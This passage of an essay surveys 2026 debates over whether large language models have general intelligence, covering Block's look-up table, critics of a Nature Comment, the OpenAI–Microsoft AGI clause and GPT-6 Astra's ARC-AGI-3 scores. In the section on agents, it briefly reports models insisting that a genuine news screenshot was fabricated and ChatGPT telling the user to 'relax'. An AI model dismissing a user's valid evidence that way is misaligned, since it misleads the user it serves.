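Nine months later, a Google team tested this on questions that people find easy. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts in families of four closely related questions. In one prompt, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The team chose starting questions that are simple, relatable and surprising to see a leading model fail, then tested 18 models.

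The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The team counted a family of related questions as solved only if a model succeeded consistently across those questions and over repeated tries. By that standard, the same five models solved an average of 85.8% of families, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Weaker models' scores fell much further. One solved nearly every family when a single success was enough, but only 18.6% consistently.

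Some of that drop is simple arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. For the best models, the result therefore looks more like occasional slips adding up than a collapse whenever the wording changes. Still, the difference between 97% and 99.9% matters a great deal to an employer who gives an agent hundreds of easy steps a day.

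Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting a model reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. Kelly and colleagues point out that these models come from the same generation that produced the autumn's proofs. By November the critics' description fitted the models' handling of images better than their handling of text. The critics' case is stronger because the evidence comes from Google, which sells such models and has no obvious reason to exaggerate their faults.

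*Humanity's First Exam* is itself a benchmark, built to find embarrassing mistakes, so its error rates do not carry over to ordinary work. Chen's group could also reply, as it did on hallucination, that people make mistakes too.

### Agents with their makers' politics

Sequoia's essay had faced different objections in January. Lewis Liu gave three reasons for refusing the AGI label in his City AM column, which a blog reposted on 25 January as *The Case Against Declaring Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), signed only "By CityAM".

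Liu also raised a political objection, citing research showing that LLMs reflect the ideology of their creators. Models from mainland China were extremely favourable to the Chinese state, while Western models were deeply unfavourable. Elon Musk's Grok was negative about the European Union and multiculturalism, and Google's Gemini was more favourable to both. Liu asked how an agent could "figure something out" from a mass of nuanced information if it did not start with a blank slate. He thought a claim of AGI should assume neutrality.

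Political slant seems a weak argument against general intelligence, since no human starts with a blank slate either and a partisan can be highly intelligent. Loru and colleagues found that their models wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than others, but attributed this to patterns in the training data, not partisan preference. Slant is a better argument against trusting AI agents. A biased recruiting agent could make the same skewed choices at thousands of companies whose managers never chose its politics, while a biased human recruiter affects only one company.

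Liu's second reason, the Greenland crisis, was more damaging to Sequoia's definition. He showed several models a screenshot of the Wikipedia page about the crisis, and all of them told him it was fabricated. When he cited news reports, ChatGPT told him to "relax". A person who had been out of contact for a year might also have doubted the story, but would surely have accepted it after reading the news. Figuring things out requires a system to accept unexpected evidence. Still, Liu's test was informal and does not show how often agents fail this way.

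Liu also objected that the same prompt can produce different answers. A shopper's shirt size is a fact and the pattern is a matter of taste, but models treat facts like the size as open to speculation. People vary their answers too, though they usually know which questions have only one. Liu proposed giving agents narrower jobs, adding rules-based filters and having people review anything that looks wrong. He expected such systems to add trillions of dollars to the world economy, so he was objecting to the name "AGI" and the trust it invites, not to the products.

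### The claim that AGI is impossible

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go much further than the other critics. They have argued since 2022 that AGI is mathematically impossible. Their October paper argues that the progress of LLMs does not undermine that view, but it does not name the Comment or Sequoia.

Their argument depends on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average over many players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a single player who keeps going will typically win about half the rounds and so lose about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. The average across players is therefore a poor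 predictor of what will happen to any one of them.

Machine learning adjusts a model until it makes few errors on a sample of past data. The mathematical guarantee that it will also do well on new data holds only if the new data come from the same distribution as the sample. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are complex systems that never settle into a single distribution. They conclude that no sample of past behaviour is adequate, so no model trained on one can match human intelligence.

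They also answer the objection that a computer could simulate a brain because a brain is a physical object. They accept that the mind is physical, but they argue that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10^26 particles, as well as everything around the brain that affects it, and that nobody could measure all of that.

The step from "no guarantee" to "impossible" is weak. If the assumption behind a guarantee fails, a model may do badly or well on new data. People learn from a limited past and cope with an unpredictable world, so some physical systems can do it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that brains do this in a way that mathematics cannot describe. That would rule out copying a brain, but Chen and colleagues had already argued that a machine need not be built like one.

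Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that flawed benchmarks do not prove AGI impossible. But they predict that machines will fail when tested on fresh material, because machines cannot handle sequences of text that were missing from their training data. Their paper is dated 9 October 2026, three days after OpenAI released the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

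## Philosophers who objected to judging intelligence by behaviour

Several philosophers objected to the *Nature* Comment, arguing that very different processes can produce the same output, so a good performance does not by itself show that the performer is intelligent. This objection would hold however well machines performed, unlike Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines would fail on new material, which a success could refute.

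In one example, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move onto the second board, waits for the reply, and copies that back onto the first. His play is brilliant, but the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. Anyone who saw only his moves would think him a genius, though he got the trick from a comic book.

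The story comes from the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, which Chen and colleagues cite. Much of the argument over the Comment concerned questions Block had discussed 45 years earlier.

### The look-up table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin posted the same objection on Daily Nous and Leiter Reports. He attacked the Comment's starting definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Maudlin pointed out that a large enough look-up table, a stored list that pairs every possible input with an output, could do any task that consists of reading typed questions and typing answers. He wrote that nobody would call the table intelligent, only the people who programmed it.

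Block worked the example out in detail. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is enormous but finite. Imagine that a team of programmers records every one in which one party's lines all make sense, perhaps writing that party's lines as Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would have answered. The machine then needs only a simple routine:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
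2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, types its fourth sentence, and carries on in the same way.

Block's machine can talk sensibly for an hour about anything the judge brings up, if its programmers have done their job. Block still thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because any clever pun it makes was thought of by one of the programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

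Block accepts that aliens and machines could be intelligent. He thinks that if we met Martians who traded with us and made films we enjoyed, and psychologists then found that their minds worked by mechanisms very different from ours, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent. He also denies that a machine can only display its designers' intelligence. If engineers gave it general methods of learning and solving problems, the intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is, however much the parents contributed.

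For an LLM, then, Block's question is whether someone else had already thought of the answer. This was a reasonable worry in February, when a reader on Leiter Reports quoted a new paper on AI solutions to Erdős problems, which acknowledged that four earlier AI results, announced as new, were already in the literature. By October the worry was much harder to justify, because specialists had not expected the code in the Unique Games proof.

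Maudlin asks for more than Block does. On Daily Nous he argued that we call others intelligent when we have good reason to think they are doing something "appropriately similar" to what we do. With another person, we have that reason because a human brain is at work. Maudlin thinks that holding machines to a separate standard, which Chen and colleagues regard as bias, is taking account of all the evidence. He compares it to buying fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell whether something in a grocery shop grew on a plant, but not if you know that many people have been making convincing imitations. He would trust behaviour more in a silicon-based alien, because it would presumably have evolved rather than been built by a large team of engineers.

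Maudlin is right that a thing's origin is evidence about what it is, which weakens the Comment's inference but does not reverse it. A shopper who suspects that a fruit is fake can cut it open, and researchers can similarly trace how the parts of a network produce an answer. A contributor to Leiter Reports who has reviewed this research pointed to circuits inside LLMs that pick up new patterns from a prompt. The contributor found these very hard to explain as filling in between remembered examples, but cited evidence both for and against the idea that LLMs have systematic world models. Maudlin's standard is also difficult to apply to such findings. He admits that nobody understands how people produce their answers, so nobody can say how similar a machine would have to be.

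### Could anyone build the table?

The usual objection to the look-up table is that it would be too big, and Block himself calculates how big. If there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and an hour's conversation uses 100 of them, there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

The table becomes too large to build for conversations much shorter than an hour. English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, or about five bits per word, so there are about 2^500, or 10^150, likely messages of 100 words. The table needs an entry for each. Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), cites an upper limit of roughly 10^122 bits for any process we could observe. A judge could easily type 100 words in the five minutes that Jones and Bergen allowed, so a complete table could not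 have been built even for their short Turing test.

Any real machine that passes must therefore be doing something else. Aaronson describes an argument other writers had made against the philosopher John Searle. They said that to explain how a compact program could hold such a conversation, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson found this extremely interesting but was reluctant to endorse it as a criterion for having a mind. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) grants that Block is right in principle, but argues that, on very weak assumptions about what is physically possible, passing the test is still a statistical proof that a machine is not like Block's. Shieber acknowledges that some other argument against the test might succeed.

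Block had anticipated the complaint about size and gave two answers. The first is that his machine need only be logically possible, because he is refuting a definition of intelligence, and a definition must hold in every possible case. The second is that anyone who adds "without an impossibly large table" to the definition has conceded his point, since that is a condition on what happens inside the machine. These answers show that intelligence cannot just be the ability to give sensible answers. But sensible answers may still be excellent evidence of intelligence in a world where nobody can build the table, and the Comment's main argument is about evidence.

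Maudlin's own answer is less convincing. A reader on Daily Nous asked whether any performance would persuade him that a system unlike us was intelligent. Maudlin said no, and added that LLMs prove an unintelligent system with generally good outputs "need not be bigger than the visible universe". This assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which was the point in question. The look-up table example can't show that they are, because an LLM is not a look-up table.

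The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami defends judging intelligence by behaviour more boldly. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* he agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence, but argues that its use of language shows this and that its inner workings are irrelevant. Block had considered that people might detect the machine because a table recorded last year could not discuss this week's news. He replied that an intelligent person can know nothing of current events, and that the programmers could choose to imitate someone cut off from the news, like Robinson Crusoe.

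### Behaviourism and functionalism

Patrick Lin's first impression, on Daily Nous, was that the Comment depended crucially on behaviourism. Behaviourists about intelligence hold that being intelligent means behaving in certain ways, or being able to. Functionalists also require the right internal states, defined by their causes and effects. For functionalists, therefore, two systems can behave identically while only one is intelligent. Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism* that functionalists accuse behaviourists of ascribing minds to things that do not have them.

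As functionalists, Chen and colleagues can agree with Block that the table is not intelligent. It has no beliefs that change when other beliefs change, only a list and a way of searching it. But they also say that we should judge machines as we judge one another, without looking inside. Defining intelligence by internal states while detecting it by behaviour is consistent only if hardly anything except the right internal states could produce the behaviour. The size of the table is a good reason to believe this about long conversations, but it rules out only one alternative, the table itself.

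Functionalism has its own critics. Block casts doubt on it by describing a body that looks and acts like a person but is run by a network of tiny people, who together reproduce the workings of a human mind. A functionalist should say that this creature thinks. In Searle's better-known example, the Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book to answer questions in Chinese. His answers are fluent, but he understands none of them. Elisa Freschi, one of the Comment's sharpest critics on Daily Nous, hoped that it would deal with Searle, and another reader complained that it did not.

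Omitting Searle's argument is a real gap in a philosophical essay, but including it would probably have changed few minds. The argument, if it works, applies to every computer program, however capable, so it does not help settle whether the models of 2026 are better than those of 2020. Shieber thinks it rests on an article of faith "too woolly to argue against". Readers who share Searle's intuition will reject the Comment's conclusion, as they would have before LLMs existed.

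### Two black boxes

Vannacci's letter, which *Nature* published on 9 April, makes the argument from origins differently. He bases his claim that text prediction already explains what an LLM does on an objection to how the Comment compares LLMs with human minds. The Comment treats both as black boxes and compares their outputs, a symmetry he calls "fictitious". He argues that human intelligence is a natural phenomenon and the source of our concept of intelligence, whereas people designed and built LLMs.

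In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer version for Italian readers, Vannacci anticipates the objection that engineers often cannot retrace how a model arrived at a particular answer. He accepts this, but considers a system complex rather than mysterious if engineers know its architecture and what they trained it to do.

Leon Bergen, the member of the San Diego group who studies how LLMs work, takes nearly the opposite view. He admits that researchers do not know why they succeeded. In Johnson's account, he also says that LLMs learned about the world in ways unlike human learning, and that researchers cannot explain in detail how the models' abilities emerged.

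Vannacci is right about the training procedure, and Bergen is right about the network it produces. Engineers write the procedure and know exactly what it does. But the procedure then adjusts billions of numbers inside the network that nobody chooses, and nobody knows what most of them contribute. Similarly, biologists know that natural selection shaped the brain, and they know a good deal about how selection works, but this does not tell them how anyone does long division. If knowing the process that shaped a system were enough to explain its behaviour without mentioning intelligence, we could explain human behaviour that way too.

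Text prediction is also only part of how developers train these models. The Leiter Reports contributor who reviews research on the inner workings of LLMs listed several later stages. In some, developers reward a model for answers that people prefer. In others, they reward it for correct solutions to large numbers of problems, which reinforces the methods that work. The model still writes its answer piece by piece, but it has learned to do more than continue a text plausibly.

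People do not fully understand how their own minds work either. *Shared Minds* (Tremblay, 2026) compares human and artificial cognition across 363 articles and finds shared weaknesses, including biases, distorted memories and decisions that are hard to explain. These parallels will not persuade Vannacci or Maudlin, because two systems can share a weakness for different reasons.

### What intelligence is and how to detect it

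In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, a blog post of 7 February, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) calls the Comment's arguments "underwhelming" and says they beg the question, assuming what they are meant to prove. He begins by separating the metaphysical question of what it would be for an AI system to have intelligence from the epistemological question of how we could find out whether it does.

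Shieber illustrates the difference with a cold and fluency in Italian. A boy can fake a cold to get out of school because the symptoms are separate from their hidden cause, a germ. But somebody who has chatted with you in perfect Italian for an hour cannot have been faking fluency, because speaking that way is what fluency is. If intelligence resembles fluency, good answers are enough to establish it, but if it resembles a cold, they are only a symptom and we have to ask what else could have produced them.

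In places the Comment assumes that intelligence resembles fluency. Feser's charge is fair against its claim that people would regard "an entity that responds accurately to any question" as profoundly intelligent. A look-up table with accurate entries would fit that description, but few people who know how it works would call it intelligent.

The objection is less fair to the argument as a whole. In a sentence that a reader quoted on Leiter Reports, Chen and colleagues decline to stipulate a definition and say that they will use real and imagined cases "to triangulate the contours of the concept". They then infer intelligence as the best explanation of what LLMs do. They infer it from good answers as a doctor infers a germ from a cough, so they do not assume that performance and intelligence are the same thing. They must still rule out other explanations, and they have done this better for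 mathematics, where the later proofs help their case, than for conversation.

### Tests that the builders aimed at

Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at the University of Cambridge, considers it circular to treat an LLM's language as evidence of thought, because engineers train the model to produce language that looks like the product of thought. In his essay for Tech Policy Press, he describes an LLM as a system that engineers designed "for the explicit task of deceiving functionalists". He writes that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but that saying it does know the law requires a further inference. Although he calls his target functionalism, he describes it as the view that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were, which is behaviourism.

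The objection works well against the Turing test. GPT-4.5 was trained on human writing, and Jones and Bergen had told it to act human, so its passing the test shows only that the training and the instructions worked.

The objection is much weaker against tests with a right answer. Driving schools train pupils to pass the driving test, and a pupil who passes on unfamiliar roads can drive. Training for a test makes it unreliable only if someone can pass without the ability, such as by memorising the route. Salvaggio grants that coding and merely seeming to code are difficult to tell apart, because code either runs or doesn't. The same is true of a mathematical proof, which is valid or invalid whoever wrote it. His argument therefore undermines the lowest tier of the Comment's evidence but not the mathematical part of the expert tier.

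Salvaggio is more persuasive about the many uses of language that have no such check. He asks how well a model would have to function to behave as if it had felt a police baton on its back. A lonely person may feel consoled by a chatbot's words while becoming more isolated. These are good reasons to be careful about what we use LLMs for. It is less clear whether they count against *general* intelligence, because a person can be intelligent without having lived through what somebody else has.

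Brian Leiter, who runs Leiter Reports, offered an example from the law. Judges justify their decisions by citing facts and legal doctrines, but legal realists hold that they sometimes decide for other reasons, such as their politics or their views on economic policy, and leave these out of the written opinion. Those reasons are therefore missing from the opinions an LLM learns from. Leiter said that, according to law professors who have studied this, LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. He concluded that they are "very good mimics" of thinking. One reader answered that this looked like ignorance and not a lack of intelligence, which seems right, since law students have general intelligence too.

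### Mistakes and learning

Other critics focused on the Comment's replies to particular objections. Freschi, writing on Daily Nous, called the article "surprisingly unelaborated" given that two of its authors are philosophers. She first discussed hallucination. Chen and colleagues had replied that people have false memories too, which she thought was a play on words. She wrote that a model does not hallucinate but "just picks the wrong statistic correlate", so it can make mistakes completely different from a person's.

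PsyPost's *Both humans and AI hallucinate but not in the same way* partly supports her. It describes an LLM's hallucination as a failed attempt to predict a suitable response, while many human errors come from shortcuts that save mental effort. But it also notes that both fill in gaps. They share some specific errors too. After seeing a list of related words, both may "remember" a related word that was never on it.

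Even if Freschi were right and all of a model's mistakes were unlike ours, this would not show that the model lacks intelligence, just as strange mistakes would not show that Block's Martians lack it. The difference would still matter a great deal to anyone relying on the model, because they could not use their experience of human error to predict where it would go wrong. Chen and colleagues answered the objection too briefly, but it does not undermine their conclusion.

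Freschi's second, stronger objection is that a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the language that an LLM needs. She thinks this difference is too large for the Comment's answer about the slow and the fast chess master to cover. In her view, the simplest explanation is that a baby recognises a pattern, whereas an LLM relies on sheer quantity. David Duffy asked whether the difference really meant that the two processes were incommensurable, and Joshua Harris replied that it was at least strong evidence that they were.

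The chess example is right about chess, but if both masters took up bridge, most people would bet on the one who had learned chess in a year, because we ordinarily count learning quickly as part of general intelligence. The definition that Legg, Goertzel and Voss popularised also required a system to learn. By that standard, slow learning counts against LLMs, though how much depends on the kind of learning. Training takes vast amounts of text, but a trained model can pick up a new pattern from a few examples in a prompt, though only for that conversation.

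### Hawking and the shifting definition

Chen and colleagues said in their Comment that requiring a body for intelligence reflects "an anthropocentric bias". Will Conner replied on Daily Nous that no serious expert he knew of required a *human* body, and that many would happily call some molluscs intelligent. As he understood it, people think a body matters because a generally intelligent system has to receive feedback from its environment and adapt to it.

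On this view, Stephen Hawking is a poor example. He had a body and aims of his own, and Conner thought it illegitimate to compare him to a brain in a vat. Conner also suspected the Comment of treating "intelligence" and "general intelligence" as interchangeable. A brain in a vat or an alien on the radio might seem intelligent to us without having general intelligence, which the Comment set out to find in LLMs.

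These criticisms show that the paragraph on embodiment was careless. They weaken the conclusion less, because a system can get feedback without a body. A coding agent, for example, runs its program, reads the error message and changes the program. Its environment is narrow, so the example will not satisfy somebody who believes that general intelligence needs the physical world. But that belief needs its own argument, and Conner, who called himself a novice on the subject, did not claim to have one.

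Daniel Story found a problem in the same passage that is harder to fix. The Comment's opening definition is already anthropocentric because it measures AGI against what humans can do, so Chen and colleagues have little ground to call a critic biased for pointing to human tasks that involve movement. Story wrote that a disembodied alien might well be intelligent but would not have AGI as they had defined it.

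The Comment could reply that controlling a body is not a cognitive task, though surgery and driving both take a good deal of thought. It could also rely on the word "almost", but would then have to specify how large an exception the word allows. Instead, it moves to a second standard, enough breadth and depth to resemble clear cases of general intelligence. LLMs may well meet that standard, but Story's objection weakens the stronger claim that they also meet the Comment's opening definition.

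### Agency

Conner's other objection could defeat the conclusion outright. He put forward a "pretty plausible idea", that a generally intelligent system must be able to carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals in new situations, and pursue those goals adaptively. Chen and colleagues concede that LLMs form no independent goals, so if Conner is right about goals, LLMs are not generally intelligent. They had replied by citing the Oracle of Delphi and warning against confusing intelligence with autonomy just because humans have both. Conner points out that this reply gives no reason to think his idea is false.

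A commenter on Leiter Reports supplied the argument that Conner had only sketched. General intelligence involves coping with new and open-ended situations, where nobody has specified the task and the system itself has to work out what is worth doing. If a user works that out instead, the system is a very versatile instrument, and the general intelligence belongs to the user. The commenter thought that the Oracle didn't support Chen and colleagues' case, because people believed that it had a divine purpose of its own and that it chose to wait for questions.

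The contributor who reviews research on LLMs' inner workings answered that models appear to plan before they write, and that reasoning models set themselves subgoals and switch to another when one fails. Models might lack independent goals by design, since companies do not want them to develop unpredictable aims. Researchers have already experimented with agents that invent their own goals. This is a good answer to the claim that LLMs could *never* be generally intelligent, but a weaker defence of the models that the Comment described, because a subgoal serves an aim that somebody else has chosen.

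Chen and colleagues have a better defence. An employee might never start anything herself but solve every problem her manager gives her, including kinds she has never seen. She lacks initiative, but few people would say she lacks general intelligence. A critic can answer that she is able to choose her own goals and probably does so at home. Block distinguished dispositions from capacities. Someone may have the capacity to act intelligently without being disposed to use it, for instance because she thinks it is not in her interest. Chen and colleagues concede that LLMs *do not* form independent goals, which is a statement about their dispositions. To refute them with this concession, a critic would have to show both that general intelligence requires the capacity to form such goals and that LLMs lack it. Conner offered the first claim as plausible and did not try to prove either.

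## Commentators who thought the term AGI was the problem

In *Turing cycles*, P. D. Magnus objected to asking whether AI has human-level intelligence at all. Most of the other philosophers who objected to the *Nature* Comment accepted that question and disputed the answer. Magnus also thought the Comment got some details wrong, but he considered this a smaller problem and did not fault the Comment for being brief.

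Magnus noticed that Chen and colleagues start out writing about general intelligence and then slip into writing about AGI. Ordinary people have general intelligence, but "AGI" makes many readers think of superintelligence or of Commander Data from *Star Trek*. Chen and colleagues say that they do not mean superintelligence, but Magnus thinks readers will make these associations anyway. Someone who agrees that a chatbot is generally intelligent may therefore seem to have agreed to a much stronger claim.

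He partly blames marketing, saying that people began to call all kinds of machine learning "AI" and so needed another name for anything beyond it. The dates don't fit this account well, since Gubrud was already using the term in 1997. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September article in Scientific American, Musser describes AGI as the label a few researchers used for their work during a lean period for the field in the 1990s. One of them, Ben Goertzel, recalled that "people thought you were a nutcase" if you talked about building thinking machines.

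Magnus's point about the term's associations is better supported. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who had declared AGI in 2023, told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence or are asking whether a machine is conscious. This usage raises the standard for AGI, whereas Quattrociocchi's group had complained that the standard had been lowered.

Magnus distrusts "general intelligence" too. He thinks the history of intelligence testing shows how easily people come to treat intelligence as one thing, when human-level intelligence is a "grab bag" of related abilities. He answers the Comment's title question yes in a sense and no in a sense. That fits the models' uneven abilities well, but he doesn't explain the two senses, so it doesn't much help anyone who has to act on the answer.

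### What Turing meant

Near the start of the Comment, Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence, "as we think Turing would have done". The philosopher Kenny Easwaran said on Daily Nous that he was not convinced Turing would have assumed this.

Turing had a precise idea of universality, but it was about computation. A universal Turing machine can do whatever any other Turing machine can do, given a coded description of that machine along with the input. Easwaran saw no clear sign that Turing would have applied the idea to intelligence. By his count, "intelligence" and "intelligent" each occur only once after the title of the 1950 paper, whose question is whether machines can think.

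Easwaran finds it more natural to read Turing as an ally of the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom intelligence consists in behaving in ways that suit a range of circumstances. Speed would then matter, because a universal machine that imitates a faster one gets the same answers but may take so long that we should call it much less intelligent. Chen and colleagues leave speed out of their definition.

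This weakens the Comment's history more than its argument, which depends on humans having general intelligence, whatever Turing believed. But the Comment also presents LLMs as the machines Turing envisioned, which lends it some of his authority. Like Chen and colleagues, Brockman invoked Turing, recalling in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that Turing's paper starts by asking what it means for a machine to be intelligent.

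### A word with money attached

The term AGI was loose enough to suit people who wanted different things from it. Sequoia defined it by usefulness, which let its partners talk about products that founders could sell, and OpenAI's charter let the company describe a mission without naming a test. The looseness became a problem once OpenAI and Microsoft wrote AGI into a contract, because somebody would have to decide when it had arrived. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) follows their attempts, mostly through OpenAI's own announcements.

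| Date | How the companies treated AGI |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI says it will license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner |
| 2023 | An undisclosed agreement reportedly counts AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems can generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors |
| October 2025 | A panel of independent experts must verify any declaration by OpenAI |
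| February 2026 | The companies say that the definition and the process have not changed |
| April 2026 | Fixed dates replace the trigger |

Under the 2023 terms, a machine that could outthink every human would not have counted as AGI if it made too little money. The October 2025 terms moved the decision on whether AGI had arrived from OpenAI to the panel. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. A verified declaration would therefore have saved OpenAI money, and Microsoft might have lost its rights to those methods sooner. The February statement came out on the 27th, less than four weeks after the *Nature* Comment.

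On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. Its payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and he noted that The Verge had concluded the same. Brockman confirmed this in September, telling reporters that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. He instead called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to remarks from The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

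### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported for Axios that Brockman ended the press briefing with the words quoted in her headline. Before that, he had hedged, saying he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but leaving users to decide whether Astra qualified.

Brockman was even vaguer in the Stratechery interview, which he gave before the launch. He said the model that crosses most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after. OpenAI had once expected a moment everyone would recognise, he said, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He came closest to a definition when his interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that never stops learning. Brockman thought it didn't much matter whether a system stores its memories in the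 network itself or in written notes, as long as it can learn from its users and adapt to them.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia congratulated OpenAI on X on Sunday 6 September and wrote that AGI had arrived. 凤凰网's *黄仁勋回应OpenAI发布Astra* (2026), a Chinese report drawn from *Business Insider*, adds that he pointed out that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia chips and said 400,000 more were about to come online. According to the same report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said on a podcast shortly before that AGI was at best a very poorly defined term, and that he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing term.

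Siegler, a technology columnist, responded on the day of the launch. He thought Brockman was treating AGI as the marketing term it had become, and that with the contract out of the way, Brockman had nothing to lose by using it. Siegler found this flippant. He admired the progress but expected nothing to change overnight, and asked why his computer still couldn't automatically get his mother home from the airport. He also thought the declaration distracted from more important news, that earlier OpenAI models had helped to supervise Astra's training.

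The timing only partly supports Siegler. Brockman made his remark four months after the new contract, but by then OpenAI also had a much stronger model. Jensen Huang had no part in the contract, and he had already announced AGI in March, while the old terms were in force.

### ARC-AGI-3

The most discussed evidence about Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Humans can solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organisation tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions used by those who finished each level.

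Earlier models had done terribly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 0.18%. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, the software around the model, and at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
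| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the same model but also preserves its reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders cannot read, and condenses long conversations so that Astra can reuse earlier work.

Reports usually compare 62.7% with 99.9%, but those are the best scores for each harness and come from different effort levels. The gap is 36 points when both run at max effort and 45 when both run at high. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest setting, so keeping its train of thought seems to have mattered more than thinking harder. The adapter runs were also about 3.7 times as fast.

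Which score is fairer depends on the comparison. The human testers kept their memories between moves, so the adapter brings Astra closer to their conditions. The standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued for the richer set-up before Astra came out, and the company's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised the 99.9% score.

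The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is half right, since roughly the last 36 points did come from the harness. But the official set-up that OpenAI complained about in July did not retain reasoning either, and models had scored under 1% on the benchmark that spring. Most of the rise from under 1% to 62.7% must be due to better models.

A pseudonymous essayist on the Chinese site Huxiu, 小兔子斯嘉丽, asked what deserves credit for the extra 36 points. The essayist borrows from biology the idea that the same genes produce different bodies in different environments, and proposes publishing a curve of a model's abilities across set-ups instead of one number. The proposal is sensible, and it exposes a gap in the usual definitions of AGI, which refer to "a system" without specifying whether that means the model alone or the model with its memory and tools. Chen and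 colleagues wrote about LLMs, while Grady and Huang gave the harness part of the credit.

ARC-AGI-3 also measures how efficiently a system plays. With the adapter at max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. It called the result a major milestone but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world often has neither. By December, a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored 100% with the adapter, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

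### Astra against the other proposed tests

Since neither executive had named a test, the AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed over the years. Its report of 10 September says that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. The candidates vary enormously. They include

- Turing's imitation game,
- the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must originate something that its designers cannot account for,
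- the coffee test of Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen,
- the Employment Test of the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, which is about doing the jobs that people are paid for, and
- ten varied tasks chosen by Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. It found that some other proposed dimensions had not been tested on Astra. The scores OpenAI had published were uneven. Astra got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 57.2% on the broad academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

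The society also warned against crediting one model with another's work. Within days of the declarations, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. The proof is therefore better evidence about what OpenAI can build than about whether Astra is AGI.

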